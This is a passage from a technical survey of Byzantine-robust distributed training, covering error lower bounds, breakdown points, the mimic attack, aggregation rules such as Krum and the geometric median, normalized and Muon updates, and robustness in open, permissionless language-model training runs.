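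For a Byzantine fraction δ, the same calculation gives δG²/(4(1 − δ)). Karimireddy and colleagues use this construction in their bucketing paper to prove that every algorithm has a squared error of at least order δG² on some problem. Their constant is slightly smaller because they round the variance up from δ(1 − δ)a² to δa². The result also covers randomized algorithms, since the squared gradients in the two situations sum to at least 0.02a² at every x. The proof uses strongly convex losses, so the lower bound does not come from nonconvexity.

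Keeping a record of each worker gets around the lower bound for gradient noise, but it doesn't help here because the same two workers send the unusual vectors in both situations. More rounds and larger minibatches don't help either.

A floor of order δG² is achievable. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that worker momentum, combined with an aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness with constant c, achieves a floor of order cδG². In their comparison of methods, Shi and colleagues list an earlier guarantee, by Data and Diggavi, whose floor is of order G² even when δ is zero.

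### Disagreement that grows with the gradient

So far, the single number G has measured how much the honest workers differ. A more general condition limits the variance of their gradients to G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖². With B = 0, this variance is at most G² at every x, however far x is from the minimum.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this bound fails for least-squares regression with two honest workers. Each holds one example, and the model predicts x times the input. The first worker's example has input 1 and target 0, so its loss is x²/2 and its gradient is x. The second worker's example has input 0 and target 1, so its loss is always 1/2 and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is x/2 and the variance is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough. Since x²/4 is also the square of the average gradient, the two workers satisfy the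 general condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

For convex local losses, Allouah and colleagues give constants that always work if the average loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ:

G² = (2/h) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x*)‖², summed over honest i, and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

Here x* is the minimizer of the average loss, and L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest workers' losses. G therefore measures how much the honest workers disagree at the solution, while B depends on how much the curvature varies. These constants can be larger than necessary. In the two-worker example, L_max = 1 and μ = 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

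If x is restricted to a bounded region, a larger G can make up for a smaller B. If |x| never exceeds 10 in the example, the variance never exceeds 25, so G = 5 and B = 0 also satisfy the condition. Karimireddy and colleagues cite this as a reason that a limit on B is not very restrictive in practice. But replacing B with a larger G can make the error bound too large to be useful. Allouah and colleagues estimated the constants for logistic regression on MNIST, with each worker holding images of only one digit, and the bound with B = 0 was extremely large compared with the bound that used both constants.

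### The breakdown point

When B is positive, Byzantine workers can make training fail completely even if they are fewer than half of all workers. Suppose six of ten workers have constant losses, so they always send zero, while two have the loss x²/2 and two have (x − z)²/2. The server knows that two workers are Byzantine. If they are the two with loss (x − z)²/2, the honest minimum is at 0. If they are the two with loss x²/2, it is at z. In either case, the six workers with constant losses are honest but provide no information about where the minimum is, so the server can't tell the other two honest workers from the two Byzantine ones.

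The average honest gradient is x/4 in one case and (x − z)/4 in the other, so in one of them its size is at least |z|/8. Since the attacker can make z as large as it likes, no finite error bound can hold. Yet the honest workers satisfy the general condition with G = 0. If the honest minimum is at 0, for example, six of the eight honest gradients are 0 and two are x, so the variance is 3x²/16. This is three times the square of the average gradient, so B² = 3.

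With n workers and b on each side, the same calculation gives B² = (n − 2b)/b, or δ = 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues prove that this is the breakdown point. No algorithm can guarantee a finite error once δ reaches 1/(2 + B²). Below it, they show that the squared gradient in the worst case is at least

(1/4) · bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b).

The next table gives this bound for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine.

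| B² | Breakdown point | Smallest guaranteed squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.11G² |
| 1 | 33% | 0.20G² |
| 2 | 25% | 1.0G² |
| 2.25 | 23.5% | no finite bound |

For two Byzantine workers out of ten and B = 0, the bound is G²/12, which is larger than the G²/16 in the first example. It is larger because exactly two workers are Byzantine in both cases here, whereas one of the cases in the first example had none.

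The descent argument gave a floor of κG²/(1 − κB²). With the smallest κ that any rule can have, b/(n − 2b), this equals bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b), which is exactly four times the lower bound and finite up to the same breakdown point. However, Allouah and colleagues know of no rule with that κ. Nearest-neighbor mixing comes within a constant factor of it, which is enough to match the order of the error but not the breakdown point. For example, with 5 Byzantine workers out of 100, no algorithm can give a guarantee once B² reaches 18, but the trimmed mean's proven κ of 0.35 covers only B² below about 2.8.

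Allouah and colleagues tested for the breakdown point with ten honest workers, each holding MNIST images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. They combined nearest-neighbor mixing with each of the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which would be the breakdown point for B² = 2. The test can't locate the threshold precisely, because the Byzantine share jumps from 23% with three Byzantine workers to 29% with four. These rules may also fail before the theoretical limit, so the result doesn't show that every algorithm would fail above a quarter.

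Training can still succeed when honest workers hold different data. In a least-squares test with seven honest workers, each holding one example, and three Byzantine workers, training with the trimmed mean and mixing succeeded under four attacks. In a second test with 20 honest workers, the predicted error followed the measured error closely when few workers were Byzantine. When more than a quarter were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the initial loss, so it was uninformative.

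### Bounds for every algorithm and bounds for a given κ

The lower bounds of Karimireddy et al. and Allouah et al. apply to every algorithm that learns about the data only from the workers. A second kind of lower bound applies when nothing is known about the aggregation rule except its κ. For B = 0, Shi et al. prove that the squared gradient can stay at order κG² in this setting. Theorem 4.1 of Ruan et al. extends this bound to κG²/(1 − κB²).

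Ruan and colleagues construct the worst-case rule for the proof, as they did in their lower bound for gradient noise. This rule drives the model toward the minimum of a different objective. The theorem therefore does not establish how well a particular rule performs.

With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, G² = 0.25 and B = 0, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.028. The median's proven κ of 8.35 gives an upper bound of about 2.1 on its error, ignoring constants. Its actual worst case could lie anywhere between these two values.

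The median can do much worse than the lower bound on error that applies to every algorithm. In the earlier example, 50 honest workers are at −1, 50 are at +1 and one Byzantine worker is at +1. If each worker's gradient is x plus its number, the median moves the model to x = −1, although the honest minimum is at 0. The squared honest gradient at x = −1 is G², while the lower bound is 0.0025G².

### The mimic attack

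The Byzantine worker in that example only copies an honest one. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into the *mimic attack*, in which all Byzantine workers choose one honest worker and send exactly what it sends. No filter can tell the copies from the original using the vectors alone. The attack gives too much weight to the copied worker's data.

The attackers choose a target by observing the honest vectors for about one pass over the data and finding the direction in which these vectors vary most. They then copy the worker whose vectors extend farthest in that direction. This takes little computation because they can update their estimate of the direction after every round instead of storing all the vectors.

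If 5 Byzantine workers all copy the gradient of one of 20 honest workers, that worker's weight under plain averaging rises from 5% to 24%. Krum is more vulnerable. Each of the six identical gradients has five neighbors at distance zero, which lowers its score, so Krum tends to select that worker's gradient repeatedly.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with these 25 workers and no momentum. For the case with different data, they sorted the images by digit and divided them among the honest workers in order, so each worker held mostly one digit. The table gives test accuracy under the attack.

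| Rule | Similar data | Sorted by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The attack did little harm when workers had similar data, because copying a typical gradient introduces almost no bias. With sorted data, Krum lost 53 percentage points and the median 27, while plain averaging lost less than one. Averaging still has no protection against extreme vectors, so this result is no reason to use it. The results for Krum and the geometric median varied by several points between runs. Bucketing in pairs raised the geometric median to 91.2%, but Krum reached only 53.2%.

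Centered clipping came close to averaging, possibly because its clipping radius of 10 left most honest vectors unchanged, which would make the rule nearly an average. If so, the same radius would allow larger errors under other attacks.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that when a few Byzantine workers trained on false labels, Krum almost always selected one of them. A likely reason is that the Byzantine workers sampled from the whole dataset, so their gradients resembled one another, while each honest worker had a different part of the data.

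### Adaptive clipping

The two-situation argument assumes that the server has only the workers' vectors, that training should produce a single model, and that this model should minimize the equally weighted average of the honest losses. It also assumes that the honest workers still disagree at the minimum. A method can avoid the barrier only by changing one of these assumptions.

Adaptive clipping changes none of them. It caps the length of each vector at a limit computed from the current round's vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues called choosing the radius for centered clipping automatically an important open question. Their fixed formula for the radius worked in most of their tests but failed against false labels with β = 0.99. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2025) addresses adaptive limits, and Ruan and colleagues list it among the works that use the (G, B)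 condition.

Any limit that the server computes from the received vectors is the same in both situations, so the lower bound still applies. Suppose the server shortens the two longest vectors to the length of the third longest. In the ten-worker example at x = 0, eight vectors are zero, so the server shortens the other two to zero. The model then stays at 0, even if those two workers are honest. A better limit can only bring a method closer to the bound.

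### Models that can fit all honest data

If one model minimizes every honest worker's loss, their gradients are all zero there and G = 0. This can happen when a model has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the gradient then converges to zero at the same rate as with identical data, provided B² < 1/(60cδ). With c = 1 and δ = 0.2, B² must be below 0.083. In their experiments, B² fell as they widened the network.

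Extra parameters can reduce G to zero without making the problem easy. In the ten-worker example, suppose the two unusual workers have the loss (y − a)²/2, where y is a second parameter that doesn't affect the other workers' losses. If all ten workers are honest, x = 0 and y = a minimizes every loss. Now suppose two of the other eight are Byzantine and send gradients that pull y toward a different value. The six remaining honest workers send zero for y, so the server again has two workers pulling one way and two pulling another. This is the tie at the breakdown point, with G = 0 and B² = 3. Fitting all the data therefore helps only if enough honest workers also provide information about each part of the model.

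### Learned weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, change the objective. Their server chooses a weight wᵢ for each worker together with the model and minimizes

w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x).

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, no weight can exceed a set limit, and at most a set number can be positive. If that number is n − b and the limit is 1/(n − b), the server must choose n − b workers and weight them equally, and it looks for the group that a single model can fit best.

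Each training step takes two exchanges with the workers. The server first collects gradients and computes a trial update using the workers' current weights. It then sends the trial model to the workers, which report their losses and gradients there. The server raises a worker's weight if its reported loss is low and its gradient agrees with the direction of the update.

In the ten-worker example, adding a constant to the two unusual losses turns them into (x − a)²/2, which is never negative. The eight workers with loss x²/2 can then reach an average loss of 0, and no other group of eight can. If the losses are reported correctly, the optimal solution for the new objective excludes the two unusual workers and returns x = 0, whether or not they are honest. But if they are honest and their data matter, the gradient of the original objective at x = 0 is still 0.2a.

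The guarantee of Parsa and colleagues also includes an error that grows with the differences between workers. It assumes that no Byzantine vector is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, their bound allows a squared error of about 39G² from differences in gradient direction alone, which is looser than the median's proven bound of 8.35G². Part of Parsa and colleagues' bound grows with the number of Byzantine workers rather than their fraction, so it gets worse if the numbers of honest and Byzantine workers both double.

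In an MNIST test where 40% of the workers reversed their gradients, the method kept the Byzantine workers' weights low while the honest workers' weights stabilized. This attack is relatively easy to detect from the losses, because following a reversed gradient makes the model worse. Parsa and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed existing ones across five attacks and two datasets, and that its advantage was largest when the workers' data differed strongly and many workers were Byzantine.

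### A small trusted dataset at the server

A server with its own clean data has information that the Byzantine workers can't change. In the ten-worker example, suppose each worker's examples are all of one type, and the server draws 20 examples at random from the honest workers' combined data. If all ten workers are honest, a fifth of that data is of the unusual type, so the probability that the sample contains no unusual examples is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the two unusual workers are Byzantine, the sample never contains any. A small sample is therefore usually enough to tell the two situations apart.

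Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use such a dataset to compute a trusted reference direction r. They adjust each worker's vector toward this direction. In the version for training without attacks, where r comes from past updates, a worker's vector g becomes

(1 − λ)g + λ(‖g‖/‖r‖)r, where λ = c(1 − cos θ).

Here θ is the angle between g and r, and c is a setting between 0 and 1. A vector that points along r stays the same. With c = 1/2, a vector in the opposite direction has λ = 1, so the method replaces it with a vector of the same length along r. The version for Byzantine workers takes r from the trusted data and adjusts both the lengths and directions of the vectors.

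Because the reference does not depend on a majority of honest workers, Xiao and colleagues can relax the usual limit on the Byzantine fraction. They report better results than the geometric median and FLTrust, an earlier method that uses trusted data, on three image datasets, including cases where workers hold very different data and a high proportion of them are Byzantine.

The method depends on the trusted dataset representing all honest workers. If the server collects its examples only from sources like the eight similar workers, it will find no unusual examples in either situation and may treat honest minority data as an attack. In federated learning, the server may be unable to obtain a representative dataset.

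### Personalized models

Another option is to give up on a single model and have each worker train only on its own data. The eight similar workers then reach x = 0 and the other two reach x = a. No server has to decide whose data to use, and a Byzantine worker can't affect anyone else. But the honest workers lose the noise reduction they would get from training together.

Each worker can instead minimize a mixture of its own loss, with weight 1 − λ, and the average loss of the honest workers, with weight λ. For one of the eight similar workers, this mixture is minimized at 0 if the two unusual workers are Byzantine and at 0.2λa if they are honest. The unavoidable gradient is therefore 0.1λa. At λ = 1/2, its square is a quarter of the value for a shared model.

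This protection makes the gradient noisier. If all ten workers are honest and the server averages their gradients, the noise variance is 0.1σ² for a shared model and 0.325σ² for the mixture with λ = 1/2. A worker with little data of its own may therefore do better with a larger λ, even though this gives Byzantine workers more influence over its model.

Workers with similar data can also share a model within a group. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier defenses that cluster workers this way. But a small group is easier to take over. If the two unusual workers are honest and form their own group, two Byzantine workers could join by first sending similar gradients. They would then be half the group, even though they are only a fifth of all workers.

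## Normalized and orthogonalized updates, and tests on language models

In the methods covered so far, a longer aggregated vector produces a longer step, so Byzantine workers that shift this vector can change both the length and the direction of the step. If the server uses only the vector's direction, they can still change the step's direction but not its length.

### Steps of fixed length

Let R be the output of the aggregation rule when the server applies it to the workers' momenta. Normalized SGD updates the model by

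xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γR/‖R‖,

so every step has length γ. The server still needs a robust rule, because under plain averaging a single worker can choose the direction of R in every round.

For an L-smooth loss, inserting this step into the quadratic cap gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ‖∇f(xₜ)‖ + 2γ‖R − ∇f(xₜ)‖ + Lγ²/2.

The aggregation error counts twice because R can be shorter than the gradient and can also point in a different direction. The inequality contains unsquared norms, so the resulting theorems bound the gradient norm itself.

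Normalization does not remove the error floor. In the earlier one-parameter example with a fixed error e, normalized steps also move x toward −e, then keep crossing it. The steps don't shrink as the model approaches a solution, so γ has to be small.

### Muon

Most parameters of a neural network belong to matrices, and Muon uses this structure. The singular value decomposition writes a momentum matrix M as

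M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v's, and the singular values s₁, s₂, … are positive. Muon orthogonalizes M by replacing every singular value with 1. The weight matrix W then changes by

W ← W − γ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …).

Computing the decomposition exactly is slow, so implementations approximate the result with a few matrix multiplications, known as Newton–Schulz iterations.

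In both normalized SGD and Muon, the step d minimizes ⟨R, d⟩ among all steps of size at most γ. The size of a step is its Euclidean norm in normalized SGD and its largest singular value in Muon. The guarantees for Muon are stated in terms of the gradient's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

For example, suppose M is a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Normalized SGD moves these two entries by about γ and 0.01γ, while Muon moves both by γ. If Byzantine workers change the 0.1 to −0.1, the normalized step hardly changes, but one of the two diagonal entries in Muon's step changes sign. This does little harm because the loss is nearly flat in that direction. Ignoring curvature, if M was the true gradient, the expected decrease in loss from Muon's step falls only from 10.1γ to 9.9γ.

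### Losses whose curvature grows with the gradient

Ordinary L-smoothness limits the curvature of the loss everywhere. The function x⁴ violates it for every L, because its curvature is 12x². Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, use a weaker condition. A loss fᵢ is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if, for all x and y,

‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fᵢ(y)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁ · max ‖∇fᵢ(u)‖) · ‖x − y‖,

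where the maximum is over all points u on the line segment between x and y. The curvature can therefore grow in proportion to the gradient. The function x⁴ satisfies the condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, and setting L₁ = 0 gives ordinary smoothness. Bolatov and colleagues cite evidence that curvature often grows with the gradient norm when deep networks train.

Ordinary gradient descent can overshoot on such losses. On x⁴ with step size γ = 0.01, it jumps from x = 10 to −30 and then to 1,050. Under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, the gradient remains informative over a distance of about ‖∇f‖/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖). This distance is close to 1/L₁ where the loss is steep, so a step of fixed length works better there than one that grows with the gradient.

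### Guarantees in the gradient norm

Bolatov and colleagues apply the normalized update to worker momenta. They measure the rule's error by distances instead of squared distances:

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖ ≤ κ₁ · (1/h) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖, summed over honest i.

Here ḡ is the honest average, and κ₁ is a first-moment version of the robustness coefficient κ. They set γ in proportion to T^(−3/4) and 1 − β in proportion to T^(−1/2), and assume that the honest workers' data differ by at most G, with B = 0. The smallest expected gradient norm over the run is then at most of order

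T^(−1/4) + 4κ₁G.

The first term falls like T^(−1/4), the usual rate for the gradient norm in SGD, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The theorem is only an upper bound, so it doesn't establish Bolatov and colleagues' claim that the second term is irreducible. The known lower bound on the gradient norm is of order √δ·G, which is much smaller than the second term when few workers are Byzantine.

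In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik prove a similar guarantee for Muon and other norms, under L-smoothness in the chosen norm. Their quality factor a bounds the rule's expected error as a multiple of the average distance between two honest vectors. They also allow the honest workers' average disagreement to grow with the gradient, up to G + B‖∇f‖. If 4aB < 1, the gradient norm averaged over the run has the floor

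4aG/(1 − 4aB),

and with the same choices of γ and β the rest of the bound falls like T^(−1/4).

The floor does not vanish as the Byzantine fraction falls, because in general a is at least 1/2 for every rule. The earlier proof of the lower limit on κ, in which workers send 0 or 1 and the rule has to return 0, also shows this. If one honest worker out of 100 sends 1, the other 99 send 0, and one of those 99 is Byzantine, then the honest average is 1/99 and the average distance between two honest vectors is 2/99, so the error is half that distance. The squared error is only 1/98 of the honest variance, which is why κ can approach zero even though a cannot.

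Malinovsky and colleagues also prove a version based on squared distances. Its floor can shrink like √δ, but it gains a factor that depends on the size of the matrices, about 23 for a single 512 × 512 matrix. For the first version, they show that a geometric median using the nuclear norm has a = 8/3 when 20% of the workers are Byzantine, so the condition on B becomes B < 0.094. That median may be slow to compute. Their experiments use the ordinary geometric median instead, and they do not claim this guarantee for it.

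### Heavy-tailed noise

All the bounds above assume that gradient noise has finite variance. Some distributions have a finite mean but infinite variance, such as the one with density 1.5/x^2.5 for x > 1, whose mean is 3. With noise like this, honest workers occasionally send extremely large gradients. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues assume only that the expected value of ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ is at most Mᵖ for some 1 < p ≤ 2.

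In their method, each honest worker shortens any gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ before adding it to its momentum. The server aggregates the momenta and takes a normalized step. A low threshold distorts the honest average, while a high one lets too much noise through. With a suitable λ, and leaving out logarithms, the average gradient norm is with high probability at most of order

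((1/n + √κ)/T)^((p − 1)/(3p − 2)) + √κ·G,

if κ is bounded. For p = 2, the first term falls like T^(−1/4). For p = 1.5 it falls like T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds instead of 16. The floor matches the √δ·G lower bound in order if κ is proportional to δ. The assumption is still restrictive in another way, since it caps the full gradient at length M everywhere. Even x²/2 violates this unless x stays in a bounded region.

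Tao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. Against reversed gradients, it raised accuracy from 44.3% to 48.3% with Krum and from 18.6% to 21.7% with the geometric median, both applied after nearest-neighbor mixing. The baseline, from *Fixing by Mixing*, uses neither clipping nor normalized updates, so the gain may not come from clipping alone.

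### Image classifiers

Malinovsky and colleagues compared four updates on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. All four used worker momentum with β = 0.9, bucketing in pairs and the geometric median. The table gives test accuracy after up to 500 rounds for ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters. The sign update uses only the sign of each coordinate. In the directional attack, Byzantine workers shift every coordinate of the honest average by about 0.45 standard deviations against its sign.

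| Update | No attack | Reversed average | Mimic | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.8% | 29.2% | 29.7% | 25.1% |
| Normalized SGD | 49.0% | 34.8% | 44.3% | 30.4% |
| Sign | 54.3% | 41.6% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Muon | 88.0% | 78.4% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

Muon's lead comes mostly from faster training. Under the directional attack, its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, about as much as SGD's. Its accuracy under this attack was also uneven across classes, at only 25% on the worst of the ten. On ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 5 million parameters, Muon reached 47.1% accuracy under the directional attack, and the sign update reached 35.0%.

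A second experiment separated resistance to attacks from training speed. Muon and an update that normalizes each matrix by its length both started from the same trained model and ran for 200 more rounds. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4% and the normalized update reached 90.8%. When Byzantine workers sent −5 times the honest average, these results fell to 85.0% and 82.4%. Muon's result fell by 1.9 points less (95% interval 0.6 to 3.3), so orthogonalization itself seems to add only a little protection.

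Under the milder attacks, plain averaging did as well as the geometric median or better, partly because of normalization. If 5 of 25 workers send the reversed honest average, the plain average keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.6 times its length, and normalization restores the length. But if they send −5 times the honest average, the plain average reverses direction. In a stronger test, the attacker tried four candidate vectors against the geometric median in every round and sent the most damaging one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

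Under the directional attack, Muon's accuracy rose from 73.4% without momentum to 82.7% at β = 0.7, then fell to 74.0% at β = 0.9 and 51.0% at β = 0.97. Accuracy without an attack also fell at β = 0.97, so the lag from momentum probably explains part of the decline under attack in a run this short.

### Small language models

Bolatov and colleagues trained a character-level GPT with about 0.4 million parameters on roughly a million characters of Shakespeare. Three of the 20 workers were Byzantine. They measured perplexity, where a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely characters. Across three attacks and three aggregation rules, normalized momentum ended between 10.1 and 10.7, and the full range across methods was roughly 10 to 12. The gap was clearer in their MNIST test with reversed gradients, where normalized momentum reached 86% accuracy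 and the two unnormalized versions reached at most 82%.

Malinovsky and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter language model that predicts text byte by byte. They used TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories, with seven honest workers, two Byzantine workers, and the geometric median as the aggregation rule. The table gives perplexity per byte (lower is better) on unseen stories after 1,200 rounds. AdamW is a standard optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

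| Update | No attack | Strong directional attack | −5 × honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| Normalized SGD | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The attacks seriously harmed only SGD, perhaps because they mainly shortened the aggregated vector, which the other updates compensate for. But SGD's best step size was at the edge of the range tested, so its results might improve with more tuning. Muon had the lowest perplexity throughout, though the directional attack harmed it about as much as AdamW.

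Production language models commonly have billions of parameters, at least a hundred times as many as this one. The training run was also small, with the seven honest workers processing about 34 million bytes of text in total at the reported batch sizes.

Larger models also slow down nearest-neighbor mixing, which has to compare full vectors. Tao and colleagues speed up the comparisons by having each worker also send a short random projection of its vector, which approximately preserves distances. They report accuracy similar to ordinary mixing, with lower running time and memory use. The server still has to average the full vectors, and it would need to check the projections, because a Byzantine worker could send one that does not match its vector.

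### Runs open to outside contributors

Some much larger runs have accepted contributors over the internet. Without registration, one attacker can join under many names, so nobody can guarantee that fewer than half the participants are Byzantine.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a system that rewards useful contributions and reports training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with open participation through the Bittensor blockchain. Rewards give selfish participants a reason to do the work but may not deter an attacker who is willing to lose money.

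*Covenant-72B* (2026) uses this system, called Gauntlet, for a model with 72 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the TinyStories model. Participants submit the changes that their local training makes to the model. A validator, which checks their work, then

1. runs quick checks on every participant, for instance that its model is in step with the shared one,
2. measures on small data samples how much some of the submissions reduce the loss,
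3. compares the improvement on a participant's assigned data with that on other data, to detect copying or training on the wrong data,
4. combines these results with a ranking kept over time and selects the round's contributors.

The system also rescales submissions relative to their median length before combining them, so no participant can dominate with a huge vector.

A rescaled submission can still point in a harmful direction. Suppose all submissions have length 1, and honest ones have a component of 0.1 along the useful direction, with the rest being noise that averages out. If 20% of the selected participants submit vectors pointing exactly opposite to the useful direction, the average has a component of 0.8 · 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.12, and the model gets worse. The validator's loss tests would have to catch these submissions. A small-bias attack is harder to catch this way, because its vectors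 can still reduce the loss on a small sample.

*Agora* (2026) reports another open run, Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Each node holds only part of the model, so a faulty node could send other nodes wrong intermediate results as well as wrong gradients. Honest nodes would then compute their gradients from bad inputs, which the standard fault model does not cover.

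These runs show that open training can work at a scale far beyond the controlled experiments. But we cannot tell from a successful run how many participants were malicious, so we cannot infer what fraction of coordinated attackers a defense would withstand.

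## Local steps, partial participation, compression and asynchrony

Most of the theory so far assumes that every worker joins every round and sends a full vector computed at the server's current parameters. This is impractical over slow networks or on phones that are often offline. Practical systems therefore let workers take several steps between messages, use only some workers each round, compress the messages, or stop waiting for slow workers. Each change either makes the honest vectors less alike or can raise the Byzantine share among the vectors the server combines, and both effects increase the aggregation error.

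### Local steps

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analyze FedRo, a robust version of the standard federated training method. In each round

1. the server sends x to the participating workers,
2. each honest worker copies x and takes K steps of size η along its own minibatch gradients,
3. each worker sends the total change in its copy,
4. the server applies a robust rule to these changes and adds the result to x.

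Dividing the change in an honest worker's copy of the parameters by −ηK gives the average of its K gradients. If the copy hardly moved during the round, this average would have noise of variance σ²/K instead of σ². But each copy moves toward the minimum of its own worker's loss, which is known as drift, so different workers compute their later gradients at different parameters.

Drift causes errors even when no worker is Byzantine. Suppose two honest workers have losses x²/2 and 3(x − 1)²/2, whose average has its minimum at 0.75. With step size η = 0.1 and K = 10 local steps, each worker gets most of the way to its own minimum in every round, and plain averaging settles at 0.60. With η = 0.01, it settles at 0.73.

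In the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, drift adds a squared error of order η²L²K(σ² + KG²), so η has to shrink at least in proportion to 1/K. If n′ workers participate in each round, the average squared gradient norm is then, leaving out constants and faster-shrinking terms, at most

√(LΔ₀(σ²/K + G²)/(n′T)) + κ(σ²/K + G²).

The drift term falls like T^(−2/3), so it does not affect the floor. In the earlier example with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the floor is 0.56 for K = 1 and 0.16 for K = 10, and it approaches 0.11 as K grows. A minibatch K times as large would reduce the noise equally with the same number of gradients and no drift. These floors omit the bound's constants. With the constants included, the floor for K = 10 is 117, although the squared gradient in this example is at most 2 at the start.

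Earlier, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) combined local steps with a filter from high-dimensional robust statistics. Allouah and colleagues report that the method's error is of order K(σ² + G²) even without Byzantine workers, so it grows with K.

In tests with 150 workers, Allouah and colleagues raised K from 5 to 35, with η proportional to 1/K. Accuracy under the stronger attacks improved on both handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. This agrees with the theory, but each participating worker computed seven times as many gradients per round at K = 35 as at K = 5.

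### The risk in sampling workers

Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server draws 10 at random in each round. On average two of the ten are Byzantine, but in about 2.5% of rounds at least five are. No rule can give a guarantee in such a round, because at least half the vectors come from the attacker. The chance of at least one such round is 92% over 100 rounds, and 1,000 rounds contain about 25 on average. A single such round can ruin the model, since nothing limits how far the attacker moves it.

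Drawing 30 workers makes a tie or a Byzantine majority much rarer, at about four rounds in a million. The server's rule still needs a limit on how many Byzantine workers it should tolerate per sample. A higher limit is safer but raises the smallest κ that any rule can have.

| Tolerated Byzantine workers out of 30 | Chance of exceeding this in 1,000 rounds | Lower limit on κ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26% | 2 |
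| 13 | 3.9% | 3.25 |
| 14 | 0.4% | 7 |

If all 100 workers participated in every round, the limit would be 0.33. Sampling therefore raises the error floor even if the Byzantine workers never gain a majority.

Allouah and colleagues give a general condition for a safe sample. If the server draws n′ workers and its rule tolerates b′ of them, the count stays within b′ in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − q when

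n′ ≥ ln(T/q)/D,

where D = a·ln(a/δ) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − δ)) and a = b′/n′, with a between δ and one half. The quantity D measures how unlikely a Byzantine share of a is when the true share is δ. For 500 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, a slightly stricter version of the condition requires 26 workers if a tenth are Byzantine and 57 if a fifth are. These numbers do not depend on the total number of workers, so sampling is most useful in very large systems.

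The condition is conservative. In a test with 150 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed only when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers. Larger samples bring b′/n′ closer to δ, but with diminishing returns. At δ = 0.2, sampling about 190 workers per round is enough to bring the floor within a constant factor of its value under full participation.

Data and Diggavi avoid the problem by requiring the total number of Byzantine workers to be less than a quarter of the number sampled. With 20 Byzantine workers, the server would have to sample more than 80 of the 100 workers.

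Worker momentum helps little if the server rarely selects the same worker twice, because the worker's past gradients were computed at outdated parameters. Allouah and colleagues therefore keep the σ²/K term in their error floor and leave open whether a federated method can remove it.

### Clipping gradient differences

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that Byzantine workers will sometimes form a majority and limit what they can do in those rounds. Their method extends Byz-VR-MARINA, in which workers usually send only the change in their gradient since the previous round. The server now shortens any change longer than

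λ = a‖x − x′‖,

where x′ and x are the previous and current parameters and a is a constant.

If the minibatch gradients are L-smooth, an honest worker's gradient changes by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x′ and x, so clipping changes to length a‖x − x′‖ with a = L leaves the honest ones as they are. Clipping also limits the changes that a Byzantine majority can send, and this limit shrinks with the step length. For L = 1 and a step of length 0.01, the limit is 0.01. If the aggregation rule's output is never longer than its longest input, the error of the gradient estimate then grows by at most 0.02 in that step.

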